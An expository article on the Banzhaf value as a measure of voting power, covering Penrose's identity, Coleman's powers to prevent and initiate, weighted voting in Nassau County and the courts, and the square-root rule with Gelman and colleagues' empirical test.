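# The Banzhaf value as a measure of voting power, and why it does not divide a surplus

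## Simple games and surplus games

In cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve when their members act together, a participant's Banzhaf value is the amount that participant adds to a group, averaged over every group the other participants could form. In a committee that decides by yes or no, it is the probability that a member's vote settles the outcome when all the others vote at random, and political scientists use it as a measure of voting power. The British geneticist Lionel Penrose worked out the idea in 1946, but hardly anyone took it up. The American jurist John Banzhaf reinvented much of it in 1965 without knowing Penrose's work, and Felsenthal and Machover (2003) list several later reinventions in *A Priori Voting Power*.

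Voting power needs a measure because votes are a poor guide to it. *Voting Power*, a survey by Napel (2017), starts with a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and pass proposals by simple majority. The first member has more than three times the votes of the third, but all three have the same influence because any two members form a majority and no member has one alone.

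Like the Banzhaf value, the more famous Shapley value averages what a player adds to each coalition, but it weights the coalitions differently. Economists use it to divide money among people who earned it together. Both values apply to the same kind of mathematical object, so people have been tempted to use either one to measure voting power or to divide money.

### Players, coalitions and worth

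A cooperative game has a finite set of players, N. A player can be a person, a state, a shareholder, or a party whose members always vote together. A coalition is any set of players, including the empty set and the set of all players, so a game with n players has 2^n coalitions. Felsenthal and Machover dislike the word "coalition" because in politics it means an alliance with some agreement behind it, whereas in game theory the members need no such agreement.

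A game consists only of a set of players and a characteristic function v, which assigns each coalition S a number v(S), called its worth. The empty coalition has worth 0. The game does not include moves, turns or information about how well the players get on.

In a surplus game, the worth of a coalition is how much money, or something that behaves like money, its members can secure without outside help and divide freely among themselves. For example, a workshop has an owner and two workers. Each worker can earn 50 a day with the owner's tools and nothing without them, and the owner earns nothing alone. The owner and one worker are then worth 50, all three are worth 100, and the two workers without the owner are worth 0.

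The literature calls a surplus game a transferable-utility game, or TU game, and the model rests on a strong assumption about money. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that every player's aim is money that is "unrestrictedly divisible and substitutable, freely transferable". The theory also lets players sign a binding agreement on the division before play begins, so that a coalition can hold its members to the deal. Under these two assumptions, one number per coalition is enough, because it no longer matters which member first receives the money.

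A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's worth with the player minus its worth without the player. For a player i outside S, this is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This difference depends on who is already in the coalition. A worker adds 50 to a coalition that includes the owner, whether or not the other worker is in it, but adds nothing to the other worker alone. The owner adds 50 to one worker, 100 to two, and nothing to the empty coalition. The Banzhaf value and the Shapley value are both averages of a player's marginal contributions.

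### Voting rules as games

In a simple game, each coalition "either wins outright or is completely impotent", as Shapley (1954) wrote in *Simple Games*, a research memorandum for the RAND Corporation. A winning coalition has worth 1 and a losing coalition has worth 0.

A simple game usually represents a vote between a proposal and the status quo, and the coalition is the set of members who vote yes. Three conditions rule out absurd voting rules: the coalition of all players wins, the empty coalition loses, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. Felsenthal and Machover paraphrase the last condition, monotonicity, as the principle that more support for a bill cannot hurt it. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (2026) requires only the first two conditions and treats monotonicity as an extra property, but most authors include it in the definition.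 Without it, a marginal contribution could be −1, meaning that a member's yes vote caused a bill to fail.

*The topology of simple games* (2025) traces the notion of a simple game to a 1962 paper by Lloyd Shapley, and a narrower version to von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. Shapley's memorandum shows that the notion dates from 1954 or earlier. Also in 1954, Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied simple games to legislatures, including the United States Congress, in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*.

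Because a simple game is monotonic, a list of its minimal winning coalitions is enough to describe it, without a full table of 0s and 1s. A winning coalition is minimal if it loses when any one member leaves. In Napel's council, the minimal winning coalitions are the three pairs. The coalition of all three members also wins because it contains a pair.

Many voting rules have a shorter description as weighted voting games. Every player has a weight, and a coalition wins when its members' weights add up to at least a quota q. The game is written [q; w1, ..., wn]. Napel's council is [50.1; 48, 37, 15], or equivalently [2; 1, 1, 1], because both have the same winning coalitions.

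Some voting rules stated without weights can also be written in this notation. A resolution of the UN Security Council needs nine yes votes from fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Leaving abstentions aside, Napel writes this as a quota of 39, with a weight of 7 for each permanent member and 1 for each of the other ten. The permanent members have a combined weight of 35, so they need four more members to reach the quota, for a total of nine votes. Without one permanent member, the other fourteen members have a combined weight of 28 + 10 = 38, one short of the quota.

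Other voting rules cannot be represented by any set of weights. In Napel's example, six players in effect form three couples, and a coalition wins when it contains at least one complete couple. If weights existed, one couple would win and so would the other two couples together, so the weights of these two coalitions would add up to at least twice the quota. A coalition of one partner from each couple loses, and so does the coalition of the three remaining partners, so the weights of these two coalitions would add up to less than twice the quota. But each pair of coalitions contains all six players exactly once, so the two totals would have to be equal, which is a contradiction. The qualified majority rule of the Council of the EU and the American system of House, Senate and President are not weighted games either. Because some games have no weights, a general measure of power has to be calculated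 from the table of winning and losing coalitions.

### The game [3; 2, 1, 1]

A game with three players, A, B and C, can illustrate most of the points in dispute. A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass.

| Coalition | Votes | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 1 |
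| A, B and C | 4 | 1 |

In [3; 2, 1, 1], the winning coalitions are AB, AC and ABC. The same three coalitions win in [51; 50, 49, 1], which the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* presents as a famous example, so the two are the same game. The weights 49 and 1 are misleading because the second and third players are in the same position. Either can complete a majority with the first player, but together they have only 50 votes and lose.

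In a simple game, a player's marginal contribution to a coalition is either 0 or 1. It is 1 when the player turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. This is called a swing, and the player is called decisive. In a vote, a player is decisive when the others have voted so that the proposal passes if the player votes yes and fails if the player votes no.

A has three swings: joining B, joining C, and joining B and C together. A has no swing when it joins the empty coalition, because its two votes fall short of the quota of three. B has one swing, joining A. B alone or with C falls short of the quota, and A and C already win without B. C likewise has one swing, joining A, so the game has five swings in total.

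A also belongs to every winning coalition, which makes it a veto player. Because the game is monotonic, we can check this by seeing whether all the other players together lose. B and C do, since they have only two votes between them. Each permanent member of the Security Council is a veto player by the same test. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) defines a dictator as a player who, alone, is the only minimal winning coalition. A can block any proposal, but it is not a dictator, because its two votes are not enough to pass one alone.

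A null player adds nothing to any coalition and so, in a simple game, has no swings. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] has no null player, but real voting bodies have had null players, including some with votes to cast. Felsenthal and Machover give the example of the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, with a quota of 12. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members' yes votes came to exactly 11. This could not happen because their weights were all even, so Luxembourg was a null player.

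### One table, two questions

Suppose A, B and C are shareholders voting on a motion to move the head office to another city. The 1 in the table then means that the office moves, and the 0 means that it stays. Nobody receives the 1. If A and B carry the motion, the office moves for C too, whether C likes it or not. Felsenthal and Machover remark that in this use the numbers are only conventional labels, and "pass" and "fail" would serve as well. The word "losing" is also slightly misleading, since B and C form a losing coalition but can defeat any motion of A's by both voting no. We can sensibly use the table to work out how often each player settles the result, by counting swings.

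Suppose the same three people, with the same votes, decide about a fund of 100. Any coalition with at least three votes can claim the whole fund and share it by agreement, and a coalition with fewer gets nothing. The table is the same except that each 1 becomes 100. These numbers are amounts of money, so the game is a surplus game, and the question is how much each person should get.

This second question is hard even with three players. Suppose A and B agree to claim the fund and split it 60 to 40. C, who gets nothing, can offer A a 70 to 30 split, which is better for both of them. B can then undercut C. Whenever A's partner gets something, A can do better with the player left out, who will settle for less. The only division that no coalition can improve on gives A all 100. Few people would call that fair, and it may not be realistic either, since B and C could promise each other not to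 deal with A separately. A would then have no partner, and the two of them could bargain with A as equals. The table of worths does not determine which of these outcomes will happen. That also requires a theory of bargaining or a principle of fairness.

The answers to the two questions are also different kinds of number. Shares of the fund must add up to 100, because the same money cannot go to two players. The frequencies with which players are decisive need not add up to any fixed total, because a single vote can have more than one decisive player. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, either A or B could defeat the motion by switching, so both are decisive.

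Theorists have treated the two questions as one for about as long as the subject has existed. According to Laruelle and Valenciano, in *Voting power*, it seems to have been Shubik who pointed out to Shapley that a voting rule has the form of a surplus game, so the recently invented Shapley value would apply to it. They call this a sleight of hand that produced a game without players, because a voting rule has only seats, and until people fill them there is no one to want the money or bargain over it. They distinguish committees that can only accept or reject a proposal from committees that bargain over its content, and add that in practice one committee often does both. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in a history of the field, are harsher, saying that theorists improperly treated influence as though it were money, which adds up and can be shared out. In 1998 Felsenthal and colleagues had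 already named the two notions separately, using I-power for influence over the outcome and P-power for an expected share of a prize.

A mistaken account of the Banzhaf value's history does not prove that the value is useless for dividing a surplus. It was built to measure how often each player settles a vote, and a player who often does so is plainly worth having as a partner when there is a surplus to claim. It would be odd if this counted for nothing in the division. The question is whether a good measure of how often players settle the vote can also be a good way to decide how much each should get.

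## The Banzhaf measure as the probability of a decisive vote

In the vote on moving the head office, A has three swings, and B and C have one each. These counts rank the players within one game, but three swings in four chances is a strong position and three in a thousand is a weak one. The Banzhaf measure therefore divides a player's swings by the number of coalitions the player could have joined. In a game with n players, the other n − 1 can form 2^(n−1) coalitions, so the measure of player i, for which many authors write ψ(i), is

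ψ(i) = (number of swings of i) / 2^(n−1)

In [3; 2, 1, 1], the two players other than a given voter can form four coalitions. A's vote is decisive for three of its four, and B's and C's votes are each decisive for one, so ψ(A) = 3/4 and ψ(B) = ψ(C) = 1/4. A has twice as many votes as B but three times the measure.

### From counting combinations to chances

The formula gives every coalition of the other players the same weight, however often it occurs in practice. At first Banzhaf had no justification for this. In 1965 he was arguing against using weighted voting to meet the US Supreme Court's demand that every person's vote count equally. He counted the combinations of votes in which a legislator could change the outcome, compared legislators by the ratio of their counts, and wrote that "No assumptions are made as to the relative likelihood of any combination". Felsenthal and Machover point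 out in their history of the field that without such an assumption he could not justify counting all combinations equally.

In 1966 Banzhaf called the combinations "equally possible". Two years later, Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, called them equally likely, and measured a person's voting power by the fraction of all combinations in which that person could alter the result. (The title comes from his estimate that a voter in New York State had 3.312 times the power over a presidential election of a voter in another part of the country.)

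If the combinations are equally likely, the fraction is a probability. Suppose that B and C each toss a fair coin to decide how to vote. There are four patterns (both yes, only B yes, only C yes, both no), each with probability 1/4, and A is decisive in the first three. If A and C toss coins instead, B is decisive only when A votes yes and C votes no. With n players, each pattern of the other n − 1 votes has probability 1/2^(n−1). The measure is thus the probability that a player is decisive when all the others vote yes or no independently, with even odds. The player's own vote does not affect this probability, since the others' votes alone determine whether the player is decisive.

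These probabilities depend on the even odds. If the voters remain independent but each says yes nine times in ten, A is decisive with probability 0.99, because A's vote is irrelevant only when B and C both vote no. B is decisive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A's advantage over B grows from three to one to eleven to one under the same rule.

Nobody believes that legislators toss coins, and the model's defenders justify it in different ways. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting Rule*, takes the even odds to reflect each member's right to vote either way, without implying that members behave randomly. Banzhaf distinguished the power inherent in the rules from a person's actual chance of swaying an election, which also depends on parties, intimidation and even the weather. He answered the complaint that his measure rests on a few rare, finely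 balanced votes by replying that we also measure a rope's strength at its breaking point.

Penrose's reason for the assumption was closer to a factual claim. He granted in 1952 that it did not match the facts as people usually understood them, but argued that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it seems to the voter. Records of real votes could prove Penrose wrong. They could not refute Leech's defence, but that defence also gives us no reason to expect a member with a measure of 3/4 to actually be decisive in three votes out of four.

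### Penrose's identity

Penrose had started from winning. His 1946 paper concerned the newly founded United Nations and how many votes each nation should have in a world assembly, for which he proposed a rule based on square roots of population. He defined a voter's power as the amount by which the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He added, without proof, that this equals half the chance of being decisive. In 1952 he doubled the definition, which made it exactly the Banzhaf measure. If r is the probability that a player is on the winning side, then

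r = 1/2 + ψ/2

Felsenthal and Machover call this Penrose's identity. To prove it, suppose everyone except one player has voted. With probability ψ, the result now depends on the player's vote, so the player is certain to be on the winning side. With probability 1 − ψ, the others have already decided the result. The player's vote is a fair coin toss independent of theirs, so it agrees with the result half the time. The player is therefore on the winning side with probability r = ψ + (1 − ψ)/2 = 1/2 + ψ/2.

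The eight possible votes in [3; 2, 1, 1] confirm this. When A votes yes, the proposal passes in three cases out of four and fails only when B and C both vote no. When A votes no, the proposal always fails, so A is on the winning side in all four cases. A is therefore on the winning side in 7 votes out of 8, and the formula also gives 1/2 + (1/2)(3/4) = 7/8. B is on the winning side in the two votes where B votes yes and the proposal passes, and in the three where B votes no and it fails. That is 5 votes out of 8, and the formula gives 1/2 + (1/2)(1/4) = 5/8. Even a null player, such as Luxembourg in the old Council of Ministers, is on the winning side in half of all random votes.

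The American political scientist Douglas Rae came to the same quantity in 1969 by asking which constitutional voting rule would least often leave a member supporting a proposal that fails or opposing one that passes. He considered only rules in which all members have equal weight, and because he assumed that one of the members always makes the proposal, he left out the case in which everybody votes no. Apart from that small difference, the rule he was looking for is the one that gives members the highest Banzhaf measure. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, extended Rae's measure to other simple games and remarked that for several years nobody had noticed it was Banzhaf's index in another form. Penrose had already stated the connection in 1946.

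Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano (2004), in *Success versus decisiveness*, argue that winning and being decisive are distinct despite this identity, and that a voter has more reason to care about getting the right result than about having been crucial to it. They prove that the identity holds under every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally likely. The proof above assumes that the player's vote is independent of the others, so the identity can fail when votes are correlated. Suppose that A, B and C always vote alike, and vote yes half the time. All three are then always on the winning side, but A is decisive only when all vote yes, which is half the time, and B and C are never decisive. Under the identity, A would be on the winning side in three votes out of four, and B and C in one out of two.

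Laruelle, Martínez and Valenciano also show that under random voting, a player is equally likely to be decisive whether it votes yes or no, but its chance of getting its way can differ between the two. In [3; 2, 1, 1], A gets its way with probability 3/4 when it votes yes and with certainty when it votes no, an average of 7/8. For B the probabilities are 1/2 and 3/4, an average of 5/8. A member who mostly wants to protect the status quo is therefore better off under this rule than the average suggests.

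### Seven voters under two rules

Because the Banzhaf measure is a probability, we can compare it across voting rules as well as between players. Machover (2000), in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power*, gives the example of two seven-member committees in which each member has one vote. One committee passes a proposal with four yes votes, and the other needs all seven.

Under simple majority, a member is decisive when exactly three of the other six vote yes. This happens in 20 of the 64 ways the six can vote, so each member's measure is 20/64 = 5/16. Under unanimity, a member is decisive only when all six others vote yes, so the measure is 1/64. Each member's share of the total is one seventh in both cases, so the shares alone don't distinguish the two committees. Machover compares this to two populations of the same size that divide their wealth in the same proportions, although one is much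 richer.

Penrose's identity converts this difference in power into a difference in how often a member is on the winning side. Of the 128 ways seven people can vote, this happens in 84 under simple majority and in 65 under unanimity. So a member who expects to agree with the others about half the time should prefer simple majority. A member who expects to be at odds with them and fears what they might do will prefer unanimity, a preference Machover calls the "Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome". That preference has some basis, because under unanimity each member can block everything, and it seems odd to say that someone with an absolute veto has a power of 1/64.

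### Power to prevent and power to initiate

The American sociologist James Coleman had already separated the two things mixed up in this oddity. In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), a RAND paper published in a book in 1971, he proposed three measures. He disliked treating a vote as a division of spoils and wanted to know who controls whether a group acts. Like Banzhaf, he counted every set of yes-voters once, regardless of voting order.

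Coleman's *power of a collectivity to act* is w/2^n, the share of all 2^n sets of yes-voters that win, where w is the number of winning sets. If a member has s swings, the member's *power to prevent action* is s/w, the share of winning sets that would lose if the member withdrew. The member's *power to initiate action* is s/(2^n − w), the share of losing sets that would win if the member joined.

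Three of the eight sets in [3; 2, 1, 1] win, so the body's power to act is 3/8. A has a veto and could defeat any of the three by withdrawing, so A's power to prevent action is 3/3 = 1. B could defeat only AB, so B's power to prevent action is 1/3. Five sets lose. A could turn three of them into winners by joining (B, C, and B with C), so A's power to initiate action is 3/5. B could turn only one of them, A alone, into a winner, so B's power to initiate action is 1/5. C's figures are the same as B's. A dictator would score 1 on both measures, and Leech uses the difference between the measures to distinguish a member with a veto from a member who can act alone. He cites the International Monetary Fund, where the United States can veto certain important decisions but cannot pass them alone.

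The Banzhaf measure combines the two powers. Each swing of A corresponds to two patterns of votes, one in which A votes yes and the proposal passes, and one in which A votes no and it fails. The probability that a proposal passes and A could have stopped it is 1 × 3/8. The probability that a proposal fails and A could have carried it is 3/5 × 5/8, which is also 3/8. A's Banzhaf measure is their sum, 3/4. B's is 1/3 × 3/8 + 1/5 × 5/8 = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. Equivalently, as Leech shows, the measure is the harmonic mean of the two powers, so its reciprocal is the average of their reciprocals. For B the reciprocals are 3 and 5, their average is 4, and the measure is 1/4. Felsenthal and Machover find it puzzling that Coleman never took this small step himself.

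For a long time many authors regarded Coleman's measures as restatements of Banzhaf's. Within any one game the measures are proportional. For example, A has three times as much as B on all of them. But the ratio between the measures can change from one game to another, as three rules for a committee of seven illustrate. The rule that requires only one vote is Coleman's example of raising a fire alarm, which any member can do alone.

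| Votes needed out of seven | Body's power to act | Member's power to prevent | Member's power to initiate | Banzhaf measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127/128 | 1/127 | 1 | 1/64 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 1 | 1/127 | 1/64 |

A member who can always raise the alarm and a member who can always veto it have the same Banzhaf measure, although their positions are opposite. Both are rarely decisive, the first because somebody else has usually raised the alarm already, and the second because somebody else has usually refused. Under simple majority, the powers to prevent and to initiate are equal, so the Banzhaf measure loses nothing by combining them. The further a rule departs from simple majority, the more useful Coleman's separate measures of these powers become.

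Using the power to act, Coleman found that the rules of the UN Security Council nearly immobilized it from the start, and that enlarging it made matters slightly worse. The original council needed seven votes out of eleven, including those of all five permanent members. Leaving abstentions aside, 57 of the 2,048 possible sets of yes-voters win, or 2.8%. Under the present rule of nine votes out of fifteen, 848 of 32,768 sets win, or 2.6%.

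### Success, luck and decisiveness

In 1980 the British political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. He divided a person's success, the probability of getting what one wants, into two parts, so that success = luck + decisiveness. Luck is "the probability of getting what you want without trying" (quoted in Lukes and Haglund 2005, *Power and Luck*), and decisiveness is the increase in that probability if you do try.

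With random voting, everybody's luck is 1/2, because a player whose wishes are a coin toss agrees half the time with whatever the others would decide without that player. A's success is 7/8, so A's decisiveness is 7/8 − 1/2 = 3/8, and B's is 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8. Each is half the player's Banzhaf measure, and Penrose had defined power as that half in 1946. Barry did not realize this. In the same essay he dismissed the Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick" because he thought it necessarily divided a fixed total of power among the members. That is true of the version rescaled to add up to 1, but not of the measure itself.

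Later writers often use the same three words to divide success differently. *Success versus decisiveness* defines luck as the probability of being on the winning side without being decisive, and decisiveness as the full probability of being decisive.

| Player | Success | Barry's luck + decisiveness | Later luck + decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/8 | 1/2 + 3/8 | 1/8 + 3/4 |
| B | 5/8 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 3/8 + 1/4 |
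| C | 5/8 | 1/2 + 1/8 | 3/8 + 1/4 |

A's 1/8 in the later version comes from the one combination of votes, out of eight, in which all three say no. A gets the desired result, but the proposal would have failed anyway. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, object that this is not Barry's luck, since Barry was thinking of people who get what they want without acting, and here everybody votes. The distinction matters in practice when people decide in turn. If a junior official rejects a proposal before it reaches a director who also disliked it, the director gets the desired result without acting.

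Barry's scheme also allows some patterns of votes to be more likely than others, and luck can then differ between voters. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier without being more powerful. The political scientist Keith Dowding extends this idea by describing capitalists as systematically lucky in a capitalist society. Lukes and Haglund object to this extension. They argue that when outcomes favor the same people year after year, unequal power is sustaining the pattern, and that calling it luck treats a political matter as if it were not one. The Banzhaf measure cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that voters have no lasting agreement or conflict of interests, so it captures only the advantage that the voting rule itself confers.

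### One quantity, many inventors

The idea of measuring votes by what they can achieve goes back at least to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. He feared that the large states would have too much power in the House of Representatives if each state's members voted as a bloc. According to Felsenthal and Machover, his rough measure came closest to counting the minimal winning coalitions to which a state belongs. They add that he had no reason to complain, because the Banzhaf measure of each bloc would have been almost exactly proportional to its number of seats.

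Penrose's work should have made the later inventions unnecessary. He wrote when many people hoped that the United Nations would grow into a world government, and Felsenthal and Machover suggest that the collapse of those hopes in the Cold War partly explains why nobody took up his work. They learned of it only in 1995, from a book by the philosopher Peter Morriss. By then Shapley and Shubik's approach through cooperative game theory had dominated the subject for decades. Coleman seems not to have known of Banzhaf's work, and Barry seems not to have known of Coleman's. People working on a world assembly, American county boards and the choice of a constitution all arrived at essentially the same number, which counts in the measure's favor. But they all used the coin-toss model, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the model is right.

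Dubey and Shapley found equivalent theories in fields from sociology to electrical engineering. Computer scientists call this quantity the influence of a variable on a Boolean function, a function whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. It is the probability that flipping the variable changes the output when all the inputs are independent fair coin tosses. The game [3; 2, 1, 1] is the Boolean function "A and (B or C)". Flipping A changes the output in six of the eight rows of the table and flipping B changes it in two, which gives 3/4 and 1/4 again.

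Influence and the Banzhaf value agree only because a simple game is monotonic. They differ for the function of two inputs that is 1 when exactly one input is 1, which is not monotonic. Flipping either input always changes the output, so each has an influence of 1. But an input's marginal contribution is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so its average, the Banzhaf value, is 0.

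## How well the measure describes real voting bodies

Banzhaf devised his measure for an argument about real legislatures, and teachers still illustrate it with the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, on Long Island. Lecture notes from the University of Alabama at Birmingham give the board's 1964 voting rule as [58; 31, 31, 28, 21, 2, 2]. A motion needed 58 of the 115 votes, a simple majority. The town of Hempstead had two supervisors with 31 votes each, Oyster Bay had 28 votes, North Hempstead had 21, and the cities of Long Beach and Glen Cove had two each.

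Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, since 31 + 31 = 62 and 31 + 28 = 59. One of them could not pass a motion alone, even with the votes of all the smaller members, since 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 = 56. The result therefore always followed the majority of the three largest members, and North Hempstead, with 21 votes, had no swings, the same as Long Beach and Glen Cove with two each.

The quota of 58 is doubtful, however. The federal appeals ruling in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors* (2d Cir. 1984) quotes a 1970 judgment that Hempstead had 57.12% of the county's population but only 49.6% of the board's vote. Hempstead's 62 votes are 53.9% of 115, but exactly 49.6% of 125. The county charter also barred any town from casting more than half of the total vote. The county would fit all these facts if it allotted 125 votes roughly by population, cut Hempstead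 from 72 votes to 62 to satisfy the charter, and kept the majority at 63. Hempstead's supervisors would then have been one vote short of passing a motion on their own, and any other member could have supplied that vote.

| Member | Votes | Swings (of 32), quota 58 | Swings (of 32), quota 63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead, each supervisor | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Oyster Bay | 28 | 16 | 11 |
| North Hempstead | 21 | 0 | 7 |
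| Long Beach | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Banzhaf's general point holds under both quotas, because the districts' swings are out of proportion to their votes. But the claim that three districts had no influence holds under only one of the quotas, which differ by five votes.

### The New York courts adopt the measure

Banzhaf's argument soon reached New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967). Residents of Washington and Saratoga counties had challenged boards on which every town had one supervisor, whatever its population. In Washington County the towns ranged from 426 people to 11,012. The counties proposed to give supervisors votes roughly in proportion to population, but the court refused to approve this without further proof. Citing Banzhaf, it ruled that what matters is a legislator's ability to affect the passage of a measure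 by voting. A legislator who represented 60% of the people and cast 60% of the votes would have all the power under simple majority rule, and one who represented 5% might never be able to cast a decisive vote.

The court found that nobody had done the calculation for the two plans, though it did not find the plans unfair. It required any board that wanted weighted voting to provide a computer analysis. The judges added that practical experience with a plan would not help, because the sole criterion was the power each legislator had in theory. Some members would always sway their colleagues through expertise, wealth or reputation, and the court saw nothing unconstitutional in that. Judge Breitel dissented, mainly because the ruling made the counties prove their plans valid when challengers would normally have to prove them invalid.

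Nassau County then wrote the test into a 1972 local law, which took effect in 1976 after more litigation. The law measured a supervisor's power by "the mathematical possibility of his casting a decisive vote", and required each town's percentage of power to approximate its percentage of the population. The first rule under this law was [71; 35, 35, 32, 23, 3, 2]. It has the same winning coalitions as the old weights with a quota of 63, so if 63 was the old quota, the computer analysis changed no member's power. The 1982 rule was [65; 30, 28, 22, 15, 7, 6], under which Long Beach, with seven votes, had three swings and Glen Cove, with six, had one.

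### The square-root rule

A county supervisor is one voter among a few, but the citizens who elect the supervisor are voters among thousands, and their chances of being decisive matter too. Suppose an electorate has an odd number of voters, n = 2m + 1, and decides by simple majority. A voter is decisive when the other 2m voters split evenly. If they all toss coins, this has probability

ψ = C(2m, m) / 2^(2m),

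where C(2m, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of them vote yes. Stirling's approximation, m! ≈ √(2πm)(m/e)^m, reduces this to 1/√(πm). Since m is about n/2,

ψ ≈ √(2/(πn)).

For 101 voters, the exact probability that a given voter is decisive is 0.0796, and the approximation gives 0.0794. For a million voters, the probability is about 0.0008. Making the electorate four times as large only halves each voter's chance of being decisive.

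When each electorate sends one delegate to a council, a citizen decides the council's vote only if the citizen's vote is decisive at home and the delegate's vote is decisive in the council. With random voting, these two probabilities multiply. Citizens of different countries therefore have equal power if their delegates' Banzhaf measures are proportional to the square roots of the populations. Penrose concluded in 1946 that a nation of 400 million should have ten times the votes of a nation of 4 million. If votes were proportional to population, the larger nation would have a hundred times as many. Each of its citizens would have a tenth of the influence at home, but their delegate would have about a hundred times the influence in the council, so each citizen would have about ten times the power overall.

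Plaintiffs put a version of this argument to the US Supreme Court in *Whitcomb v. Chavis* (1971). Marion County, Indiana, elected eight state senators and fifteen representatives at large, and the plaintiffs, with Banzhaf on their brief, argued that its voters had too much power. If a district has ten times as many people and gets ten times as many legislators, the extra legislators more than make up for the smaller weight of each vote. The Court did not dispute the mathematics, but it called the position theoretical because the calculation ignored party, race and past voting. It found that the plaintiffs had not shown enough effect in real life.

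In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Board of Estimate of City of New York v. Morris* (1989), New York City used the measure to defend the voting system of its Board of Estimate. The mayor and two other citywide officials had two votes each. The five borough presidents had one each, although Brooklyn had 2.2 million people and Staten Island 352,000. Of 552 combinations in which some member could change the outcome, each borough president was decisive in 48 and each citywide official in 104. These counts are twice the numbers of swings because they include changes in both directions. The city then divided each official's power by the square root of the population that elected the official. Brooklyn had 6.3 times Staten Island's population, but the ratio of the square roots was only 2.5, so the inequality between voters looked much smaller. The largest deviation from equal power was 30.8%, compared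 with 78% under a method based on population.

The Court rejected the calculation because it ignored partisanship, race and voting habits and did not reflect how the board worked in practice. New York judges had chosen the measure because it left out real behaviour. Justice Blackmun added that even 30.8% was too much, so the city would probably have lost anyway. Felsenthal and Machover overstate the outcome when they write that the Supreme Court rejected weighted voting in these cases. In 1974 the Court had dismissed a challenge to Nassau's weights for want of a substantial federal question, and *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16 New York counties still vote with weights.

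The square-root rule was proposed for the Council of the EU, where each national government casts a vote on behalf of its population. Felsenthal and Machover argued in 2000 that weights proportional to population would give citizens of large countries too much power. They and Penrose also gave an argument for the rule that does not depend on decisive votes. A delegate who follows the national majority overrides the minority, so the delegate's net support is the majority minus the minority. With random voting, this difference averages about 800 people in a country of a million voters, and it also grows with the square root of the population. Poland demanded square-root weights in the treaty negotiations of 2007, but the governments agreed on a double majority of 55% of the member states and 65% of the population.

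### Are large elections closer?

Both arguments for the rule require large electorates to split much more evenly than small ones. If 10,000 voters each decide by tossing a coin, the yes share has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With a million voters it is a twentieth of a point, so practically every vote in a large country would be a near tie.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked this against election results. They plotted the winning margin, as a share of the vote, against the number of voters and fitted a curve of the form c·n^α. Random voting implies α = −0.5, and α = 0 would mean that the size of an electorate tells us nothing about how close its elections are. For the votes of US states in presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best fit was α = −0.16. They repeated the test on

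- both chambers of US state legislatures, 1984–90;
- the US House of Representatives, 1896–1992;
- the US Senate, 1988–96;
- European national elections, 1950–98.

In every case α was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and overall it was around −0.1.

They attribute the result to swings of opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters at once, so a state's voters are not independent. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its vote share would vary only about a sixth as much as Vermont's, but it is about as hard to predict. To test the explanation, they removed the national swing from each presidential election and reassigned the 435 congressional districts to states at random, which destroyed state and regional patterns. The best fit for these artificial states was α = −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that random voting implies.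 This simulation is the most convincing part of the paper, because it shows that the method would have detected the square-root pattern if it had been there.

If margins do not depend on the number of voters, n, the chance that a vote is decisive falls roughly as 1/n, and a fair council gives delegates votes roughly in proportion to population. If margins instead shrink as the −0.1 power of n, this would suggest votes in proportion to the 0.9th power of population, which Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend because it is so inelegant. Forecasts of the presidential elections between 1952 and 1992 also gave voters in large and small states nearly the same chance of deciding the result. Voters in the very smallest states had a slight advantage because every state has at least three electoral votes. Banzhaf, by contrast, had concluded that the Electoral College favours the large states.

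The usual defence is that the measure describes a voting rule and doesn't forecast behaviour. Nobody would give Utah extra electoral votes because it is reliably Republican, and a constitution has to outlast the parties of its day. Leech defends the measure similarly, by appealing to each member's right to vote either way. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, but they want its assumptions to be right on average. They also point out that treating voters equally doesn't require assuming that all combinations of votes are equally likely. A model in which neighbours tend to vote alike can treat voters just as equally, and in such a model the chance of a decisive vote can fall as 1/√n, as 1/n, or at a rate in between.

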